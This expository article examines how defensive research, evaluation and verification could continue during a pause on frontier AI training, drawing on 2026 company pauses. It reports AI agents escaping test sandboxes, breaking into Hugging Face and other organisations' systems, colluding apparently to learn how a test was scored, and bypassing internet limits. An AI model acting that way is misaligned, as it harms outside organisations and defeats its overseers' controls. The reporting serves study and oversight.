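# Keeping defensive research, evaluation and verification running during a pause on frontier AI training

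## What a training pause stops, and the three capacities in question

A training pause halts the training of AI models beyond a certain size or capability, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It is aimed at frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. Public calls for such a pause go back at least to March 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, stopped or postponed parts of their own training. Few proposals would end all AI work. They usually allow research that protects people against harm from AI, tests of existing models, and checks that the parties are honouring the pause. How well this work can continue depends on which steps of AI development the pause stops.

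### How companies make and use a frontier model

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first large training run, starts from random weights. Software feeds the model text piece by piece, has it predict each next piece, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a model.

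Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training changes the weights further. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers use post-training both to make a model refuse dangerous requests and to make it better at long, difficult work. In a comment reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond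 says he thinks the newest capabilities come mostly from this second use. If Hammond is right, a pause on pretraining alone would not stop the training that produces most of them.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, without changing its weights. It takes roughly two operations per weight per token. A test in which the 100-billion-weight model writes a billion tokens uses about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of its training run. Companies once used inference mainly to serve customers. They now also run models as agents that write code and carry out experiments, so inference now contributes to AI research too.

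Developers evaluate models throughout development, testing half-finished ones to see whether a change helped and finished ones to see whether they are safe to release. Hammond lists evaluation among the steps that companies are close to automating, along with data generation, algorithm design and both kinds of training. Testing is hard to treat as purely safety work, because a developer who cannot measure a model has trouble improving it.

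A pause may cover any of these steps. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference, and also list limits on research. They separate these powers because a ban on new training comes too late if dangerous models already exist, and a government then has to control how people run those models.

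### Who pauses, and what they pause

The simplest pause is one that a single company chooses for itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the situation has become dangerous enough that stopping alone is rational, despite the standard objection that rivals will overtake whoever stops. He also thinks one laboratory's halt makes the next one easier. Mowshowitz does not go that far, but says he is less sure than he was two weeks earlier.

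A national pause needs either a law or an agreement among companies, and in the United States such an agreement could violate antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow capability development as a restriction of output, which can be illegal however good the safety reason. American companies would face less legal risk if they shared defensive work instead, for example by promising to invest jointly in safety research while each company set its own timetable.

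A pause agreement between the United States and China would be the most demanding kind for its parties. Each would worry about breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development by the other. A company that pauses alone can let its own staff and a few invited outsiders confirm it, and a national regulator can turn to the courts. The two rival countries have no court with authority over them, and neither will take the other's word. By late September 2026, they had only a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Even then, President Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

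Pauses also differ in what they forbid. A pause on size bars training runs above a stated amount of compute. A pause on capability bars models that can do certain things, such as copying themselves to new computers without help. A pause on capability cannot work without evaluation, because someone has to test a model to know whether it can do these things. A pause on size can work without evaluation, at least for a while, but better methods reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit becomes less effective as research continues. This is why some people propose pausing research itself, especially capability research, which aims to make models more capable in general or to make training more efficient.

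Barnett and colleagues grade such measures by how ready the technology is. They see no technical hurdle to defining a compute threshold. They give a middling grade to defining capability thresholds and to defining and prohibiting dangerous lines of research, meaning that both still need significant effort before real-world use. These grades are preliminary estimates, but the order is plausible because counting operations is easier than testing for capabilities, which is easier than determining an experiment's purpose.

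### Pause or pace

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best public model, for at least six months, and asked that the pause be public and verifiable. It explicitly did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and it asked for research to focus on making existing systems safer, more interpretable and more robust. In 2025 the institute called for a ban defined by capability, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

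By 2026 the vocabulary had shifted from "pausing" to "pacing". In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more signed later. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so much of the request was for verification, meaning ways to check whether others had slowed down too.

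In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that capability gains should slow because AI is playing a growing role in building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets during a test. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with governments such as China's.

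Amodei does not want a full pause. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Others do want a pause, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to stop and quoting their earlier promises to do so if safeguards fell behind.

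Most people who use the word "pacing" mean limiting acceleration rather than pausing. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, finds the term vague and proposes specifying which automated research activities pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Once a threshold is passed, its plan would give companies reasons to move computing power and talent to either wider use of existing AI or research that makes further automation safer. Under that proposal, some of the diverted effort would go to defensive research, which would therefore grow during a slowdown.

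Pausing and pacing overlap in practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Anthropic's head rejects pauses, but the company paused one step when it postponed a training run. A six-week gap in pretraining raises the same questions about who may keep working, and on what, whether a company calls it a pause or pacing.

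The US government has rejected even the milder idea. After Amodei's September essay, Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and cast AI as a contest with China that the US must win, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. At the end of that month he promised never to "stifle" the technology. His administration is less hostile to outside scrutiny. By Amodei's account, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. As of late 2026, then, a pause in the United States would have to be one that companies impose on themselves, because a pause by law or treaty would require a different political situation.

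### Defensive research, evaluation and verification

Defensive research is work meant to reduce harm from AI. It includes alignment, which aims to make models pursue what their developers intend, and interpretability, which aims to read a model's reasoning from its internal computations. It also includes safeguards against misuse and the protection of computer systems and public health from attacks that AI makes easier. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, gave representative examples when he listed what he would do with slower development: much better interpretability, stronger mechanisms for controlling models, a large effort to automate alignment research, and preparation for biological threats. The same experiment can serve both safety and capability, so a definition based on purpose is hard to enforce.

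Evaluation is testing what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its developers can stop it from doing. Each needs a different kind of test. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network gives it a network to attack and as much help as possible. A model's tendencies show more clearly when it has a choice and does not recognise the situation as a test. To learn whether safeguards hold, the tester tries to get past them.

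Verification means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. It examines a party's conduct, whereas evaluation examines a model. An inspector may confirm that a data centre has run no large training job, and an evaluator may find that a model stored there can design a virus, but neither finding establishes the other. One team can do both. Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators check that a company keeps its safety commitments and also help assess the alignment of its models and its training processes. Verification also includes the engineering needed to check compliance, much of which does not exist yet. The Institute for Progress recommends, among other things, hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre.

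### What each capacity uses up

Each capacity depends on a different mix of inputs, and a pause acts on those inputs. An inspector can limit computing power, close access to a model, or send people home, but can't switch off "capability research" itself.

| Input | Defensive research | Evaluation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Heavy use, often including the weights | Essential; deeper access allows better tests | Limited, for instance to confirm which model a data centre is running |
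| Inference | Heavy, and rising as AI agents do more of the research | Heavy for long tasks and repeated trials | Light, mostly re-running samples of declared work |
| Small training runs | Constant | Sometimes, for instance to strip out refusals and expose hidden abilities | For trying out detection methods |
| Large training runs | Occasional and contested | None of its own, though new models give it new work | Almost none |
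| Staff | Often the same people as capability research | Specialists inside and outside the company | Inspectors, chip engineers, security experts |
| Secrets | Model internals and training methods | Enough to design and interpret a test | Enough to check a claim, and ideally no more |

The row on large training runs matters most for a pause. Defensive research can do a great deal without them. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", though he thinks a slowdown would have been largely wasted on the models of 2023. Someone repairing weak points in hospital software needs to run a capable model but doesn't need to train one. But some alignment methods change how a model trains from the start, and a method that succeeds on a small model can fail on a large one. Ruling out that failure requires a large training run or a very good theory, and no such theory exists.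 Evaluators face a milder problem because they can keep testing existing models for years. But if their job includes monitoring the training process, as Amodei proposes, they could not do that part during a full stop.

Staff and secrets get less attention than chips, perhaps because they are harder to count. A good interpretability researcher usually knows how to train models, and would be useful to a capability team as soon as a pause ended. Capability staff can also move to safety work, as when Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety, monitoring and compliance during its delay. Sending such people home during a pause would protect against breakout, but it would also break up the teams that were supposed to use the time. Inspections put secrets at risk because outside inspectors can hardly confirm what a chip is doing without learning something about the program it runs, which may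 be worth a great deal to a rival. Barnett and colleagues mention AI systems that would audit a developer while keeping its information private, but give them their lowest grade for readiness.

The three capacities depend on different mixes of activities, so a single rule can leave one intact and severely limit another. For example, a government might well want to freeze every change to a model's weights if post-training is where new capabilities come from. Evaluators could still question the frozen models and give them tasks, but alignment researchers could not test whether retraining stops a model from deceiving its users, which is the central experiment for many of them.

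A pause can instead stop evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), Altman said OpenAI then paused its own testing while it improved the environment's isolation. That improvement was defensive engineering, and it continued while testing was paused. The case is also a reason not to exempt evaluation unconditionally, because testing what a model can attack is itself a risky use of the model.

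Secrecy would hinder verification more than defensive research or evaluation. If a pause required companies to keep all weights and training methods in-house, a sensible precaution against theft, their own researchers and testers could work almost as before, but outside inspectors could examine only the building and its electricity use. Shutting down every large cluster of AI chips would make verification far simpler, since an idle chip is easier to check than a busy one, but it would also end most defensive research and evaluation.

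An exemption, a rule that lets named work continue during a pause, therefore has to cover inputs as well as aims. It has to specify which inputs remain available, to whom, and who checks their use. A rule that only permits "safety research" leaves a laboratory unsure whether it may fine-tune its strongest model, or for how many chip-hours. It also leaves a foreign government unsure how it would find out if the fine-tuning turned into something else.

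## What the company pauses of 2026 stopped and what they kept

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work several times between July and November 2026. Each time, the company chose which steps of development to halt and which to continue, so these episodes are the closest thing yet to a trial of a pause with exemptions. The choices varied a good deal. Defensive work continued through every episode, at least in name. Most pause proposals would keep evaluation going, but in two of the episodes the company stopped it along with training.

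| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Staff and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Other training and testing; review of past test runs | The halt on training environments lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on the latest models, for two weeks; the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Safety work and, by the wording, reinforcement learning for other purposes | Resources moved to safety; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
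| OpenAI, from late September | An internal model had gained unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Safety and security work; weaker models; inference without tools | Restart once OpenAI was confident in added safeguards; probably over by 30 November |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | Dozens of staff moved to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow; restart in January if progress satisfies the company |

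### Tests that reached real systems

The practice networks that testers give a model to attack are supposed to have no connection to the outside world. In 2026 that separation failed at several companies. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. In August METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI's test was scored.

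Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, which it declined to name. Its staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 recorded evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August Meta reported a similar case that happened while an outside security firm was testing its model. In September Google admitted, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. So four of the largest developers had the same kind of accident within a few months.

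Government testers saw similar behaviour. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That Freedom Bunker article is partisan and hostile to Anthropic's campaign for regulation. An unsanctioned action may be far milder than a break-in, but if about one run in twelve contains one, testers can't assume that a model will stay within the bounds of the test.

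Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement and a week before its own announcement. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These environments are simulated settings, such as an office computer or a small network, in which a model does its training tasks. Evaluations of agents use much the same equipment, so a weakness in the isolation can affect both training and evaluation. This is probably why Anthropic stopped some of each.

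The pause was narrow, and the review of old runs shows how much evaluation can continue during one. Reading the records of a finished test carries no risk of a break-in, and it uncovered Anthropic's incidents. Stopping live tests removes the immediate danger but leaves the developer knowing less about its models' ability to attack computers, just when events suggest that the ability is greater than it had thought. OpenAI accepted the same loss of knowledge when it paused its own testing after the Hugging Face attack. An exemption for evaluation would have to depend on how well the tester contains the model.

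### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which a developer runs an untrusted model. Two days later, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the company's reasons were security and alignment concerns, and that the slowdown applied to releases as well as development.

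In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a more limited pause than the headlines had. The company said it had halted "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. "Deployment-focused" presumably means training that prepares a model for release, so experimental reinforcement learning would have continued. The pause was still meaningful, and if Samuel Hammond is right about the importance of post-training, OpenAI stopped a more important step in August than Anthropic did in November, though for only a third as long.

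The September pause went much further. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it began on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, with tool use "defined broadly". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead tied the decision to incidents over the summer. Both may be true, since after several serious incidents a company may act on a small one. Either way, the September pause differs from Anthropic's in July because the 20 September incident arose in training. OpenAI stopped evaluation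 because it had lost trust in its controls more widely.

Tool use means that a model acts through other software, for example to search the web, run code or send messages. Nearly everything AI agents do depends on it. Without it, engineers could no longer have the strongest models write and run experiments, which slows capability research. Alignment researchers could no longer watch how those models behave as agents, which was where the worrying behaviour had appeared. People could still improve security, question the models in plain text, and presumably run weaker models with tools. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused to do safety and security work, but the pause also stopped the tool use that much of this defensive research depends on.

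The company was trying to make its models safer, yet its September pause stopped its own safety researchers from using them. A likely reason is that such a rule is easy to apply. The company can enforce a rule based on which model is running and whether it has tools by switching off access, whereas a rule based on purpose requires someone to decide what each experiment is for. The pause was blunt, but an employee could probably tell at once whether a planned experiment was allowed. A government writing a rule for many companies would be drawn to this approach for the same reason.

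OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It had very probably resumed by the end of November. In an essay of 30 November, mainly a proposal to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the pause as something the company had done in September, at "a real competitive cost". The past tense suggests that the pause was over, but this is thin evidence. Neither Free Press Journal nor Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* gives a restart date in its account of the essay. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, says OpenAI's autumn slowdown lasted about as long as Anthropic's delay, which would mean it ended in early November, but he gives no source. New products wouldn't show that training had resumed, because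 a company can release a model that it finished training before a pause.

OpenAI also called off the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Halting a release keeps the model from customers but doesn't by itself stop the company from training further versions or using the model in its own research, so it is a different kind of measure from the pause announced a few days before.

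### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic is the only one of these companies to describe its pause as planned. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage of Amodei's second essay. Anthropic put off pretraining because it had decided that its next generation of models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that the decision was not prompted by an incident or any credible concern about one.

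Stopping at this step makes sense if the worry is theft. A model's weights exist from the first day of pretraining, and nobody can take back a stolen copy, so security has to be in place before the run starts. Much of the work Anthropic reports fits that purpose. UA.News describes it as finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, and gradually replacing outside software components with the company's own. The case for waiting on alignment is less direct, since six weeks is a short time to discover a better way of training a model. But a known improvement, or a better system for monitoring the run, might well be ready by then.

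The staff moves were bigger than the first reports suggested. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams were to follow the dozens already transferred. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that some of the people who lead capability work are among them. Dearnaley counts such moves as evidence that the delay is serious, because the company gives something up by making them. That is true, although the engineers could go back in January.

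Smaller-scale research did not stop. In the notes to his essay, Amodei concedes that it will make up for some of the lost time, but not all. If it recovers a third, a six-week delay sets Anthropic back by four weeks. Nobody outside the company knows the real fraction. It matters a lot because researchers usually test new training methods on small models first, so a developer could spend all six weeks improving the recipe for the large run before starting it in January.

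Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine its internal data and interview its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay is equivalent to about twelve weeks of progress at the earlier rate. But the delay looks smaller given that the AI help comes from models Anthropic already has, which keep running while pretraining is delayed.

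Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asks whether there was a pause at all. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and computing power to post-train them, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large cluster is too expensive to leave idle for six weeks and the chips that would have run pretraining can also run reinforcement learning. If Anthropic used them for that, it shifted its capability work from pretraining to post-training, but if it used them for alignment experiments, the delay was closer to what Amodei describes. His statement that pretraining will start later is compatible with both.

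A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker says Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The same article supplies some evidence against this. Weeks before the essay, in late October, Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing, which disclosed that the company was postponing the pretraining of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. Inventing that reason would have been risky, because a company can face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors. By this account, though, alignment appeared as a reason only later, so the essay may have made the purpose of a security delay sound somewhat grander than it was.

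Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem troubled. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. That is weak evidence, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew of the delay, but it gives no reason to think that a company that slows down for a few weeks will lose its backers.

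### The fourteen-day wait

The second essay also contains a rule that comes closer to a written exemption than any of the pauses. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for 14 days in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models, but may use it immediately for work on safety, security and compliance. Amodei compares recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, to a nuclear reaction, and the rule to the control rods that slow it. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before using it to improve the next.

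The rule restricts how people use a model but not how the company trains it, which makes it almost the reverse of the delay in pretraining. Alignment researchers get a two-week head start with the strongest model and all its tools, the kind of access that OpenAI's September pause took away. But the rule depends entirely on a judgement about the purpose of the work. A model that finds a fault in the company's training software helps both the safety team and the capability team, and someone at Anthropic has to decide whether that counts as safety or capability work.

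Fourteen days is also short. If a company produced such a model every four months, its newest model would be unavailable for capability research about an eighth of the time, and it could use the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend the period. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could choose to drop the wait.

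Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This protects the public from one danger, misuse, but does not restrict development. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than any they sell, citing people familiar with debates inside both companies. If so, judging by the products on sale would make the companies seem to have slowed down more than they have.

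### Whose word the public has

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them. The main exception is METR's review, which examined how fast Anthropic was progressing but did not check whether any work had stopped. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but readers have to trust METR's summary of material they can't see.

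A third LessWrong commenter, Jacob Young, argues that a fake pause would be exposed, because Amodei made the claim so publicly that secretly racing ahead would be outrageous and someone would blow the whistle. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, since starting a huge training run in secret would involve many employees, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety. It is weaker against a gradual stretching of the pause's terms. An engineer is unlikely to risk a career because "smaller-scale" research has grown a little, or because a project that the company lists under safety has also made training cheaper.

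The conditions for restarting are no easier to check. OpenAI had to be confident in its safeguards, and Anthropic has to be satisfied with its progress by January. Each company judges whether it has met its own condition, and each has a strong commercial interest in the answer. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why Anthropic would notice if this were true, or why it would then act on it. He also doubts that required risk reports would help much with a company determined to game them. His criticism applies to the pauses too, because neither restart condition names a test that the company could fail.

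Because the pauses were voluntary, rivals could carry on, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. Their complaint supports the case for verification, and it comes from a company that has made sacrifices to pause. Other laboratories have the same reason to want verification, since they could not check OpenAI's standards either.

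The pauses were also too short to test the most important claim about a longer pause, that researchers would make good use of the time. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Two weeks is enough to repair a faulty test environment, and six weeks is enough to move engineers and isolate a cluster. But a serious alignment project can take many months, and no company has yet stopped training long enough to show whether such projects do well without new frontier models or run out of things to learn from the old ones.

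## The argument for keeping defensive work going, premise by premise

With no long pause to learn from, the case for exempting defensive work has to rest on an argument, and on evidence from work that people did while training carried on as usual. The argument has five premises:

1. A pause lowers risk only if people use the time.
2. Researchers can do useful defensive work on models that already exist.
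3. Threats continue during a pause, because existing models keep spreading.
4. Nobody can decide when to end a pause without evaluating models.
5. Exempting this work gains more than it costs.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should want a pause to let defensive research and evaluation continue. But some of the premises are overstated, and the five together make a much stronger case for running existing models than for training new ones.

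### Premise 1: a pause lowers risk only if people use the time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, gives a simple version of this premise in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough of it before each new generation of models. Slowing down helps because it gives alignment research more time, so a pause that also stopped alignment research would defeat its own purpose.

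One objection is that delay helps even if researchers do nothing. Samuel Hammond, in the comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, points out that human work used to be slow enough to leave a gap between models, during which society could adapt and people could strengthen their infrastructure. He wants to create such gaps deliberately. During a pause, legislatures can pass laws and regulators can hire staff without anyone working on a model. Carlsmith also mentions the possibility of improving collective decision-making before deciding whether to build advanced AI at all.

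So "only" is too strong. But delay also does harm, which Carlsmith estimates roughly. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On the generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and for the survival of civilisation if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

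If the risk from AI is 20%, for example, and a year of debate and institution-building lowers it to 19.5%, the year is worth it for civilisation but not for people now alive. If alignment research cut the risk by another half a percentage point, the year would be worth it for both. Carlsmith thinks gains of this size are quite likely for some years, though perhaps not for decades. In a pause without research, all of these gains would have to come from institutions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a formal model of a pause between two rivals, in which the remaining risk also depends heavily on how much safety research both sides do.

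Debate and institutions also need evidence. Much of the argument about AI in 2026 concerned break-ins that companies discovered by reviewing their own tests. If the reviews had stopped along with the training, legislators would have had less to discuss. So the premise holds in a weaker form. A pause lowers risk more, and is worth keeping longer, if people use the time.

### Premise 2: existing models are enough for useful work

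The best evidence on alignment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done largely at Anthropic. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher to try to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

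Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it worked out how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed:

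closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The program took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

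For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 human researchers up to eight hours to devise a method. Each had worked in AI safety for at least a year, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the automated researchers surpassed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

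The comparison favors the automated researchers because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because the automated result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest either. The difference in cost is more informative. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid the humans $150 an hour. During a pause, when good alignment researchers would be scarce and time limited, such cheap help could matter a great deal.

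The study did require training, but very little. An H200 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so half an hour is at most 2 × 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, all 1,601 methods that the automated researchers proposed would use about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding inference for the researchers. That is about 1/2,000 of the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A pause with a very low compute limit could still permit this work, but a freeze on every change to a model's weights would end it.

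Computer security provides evidence from defensive work that requires no training. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access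 for about 150 more organisations.

Few of the findings in the open-source software have led to fixes. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, went through Anthropic's public records in September and found 202 fixes for 26,153 reported findings. By early November there were 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities.

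These figures understate the project's results because they leave out repairs that partners made to their own code. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the 217 in Anthropic's records. Organisations that can pay their own engineers are fixing far more than volunteers can. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday reported in October that Microsoft credits bug hunting by language models for the volume.

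The poor record on open-source repairs supports the premise. Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check reports and write patches. If so, a stronger model would mostly lengthen the queue of reports, and a pause would give maintainers time to work through it. The exemption maintainers need most is for access to existing models that can draft and test repairs. They also need money to pay people to review those repairs.

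### Whether the findings carry over to stronger models

Alignment research faces a harder objection. It aims to make the next generation of models safe, and those models may fail in ways that today's don't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. An automated researcher needs a benchmark to improve against, and nobody has written one for a failure that first appears in a more capable model. Harder failures may also appear only when a model works alone for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements would last through further reinforcement learning.

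*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility. Much of alignment research deals with vague questions on which people struggle to tell good work from bad. Automated researchers could make systematic mistakes on these questions that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. The developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they had not. That would be more dangerous than finding no solution, since people who know they have failed can extend the pause. Geoffrey Irving, who favours stopping even if no one else does, co-wrote the paper, so doubts about automated alignment don't always lead people to favour more training.

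In an experiment that bears directly on the objection, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of a half-finished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, at least when the gap is small and people already know which failures to look for. However, this is a single early experiment, and it required a half-finished frontier model.

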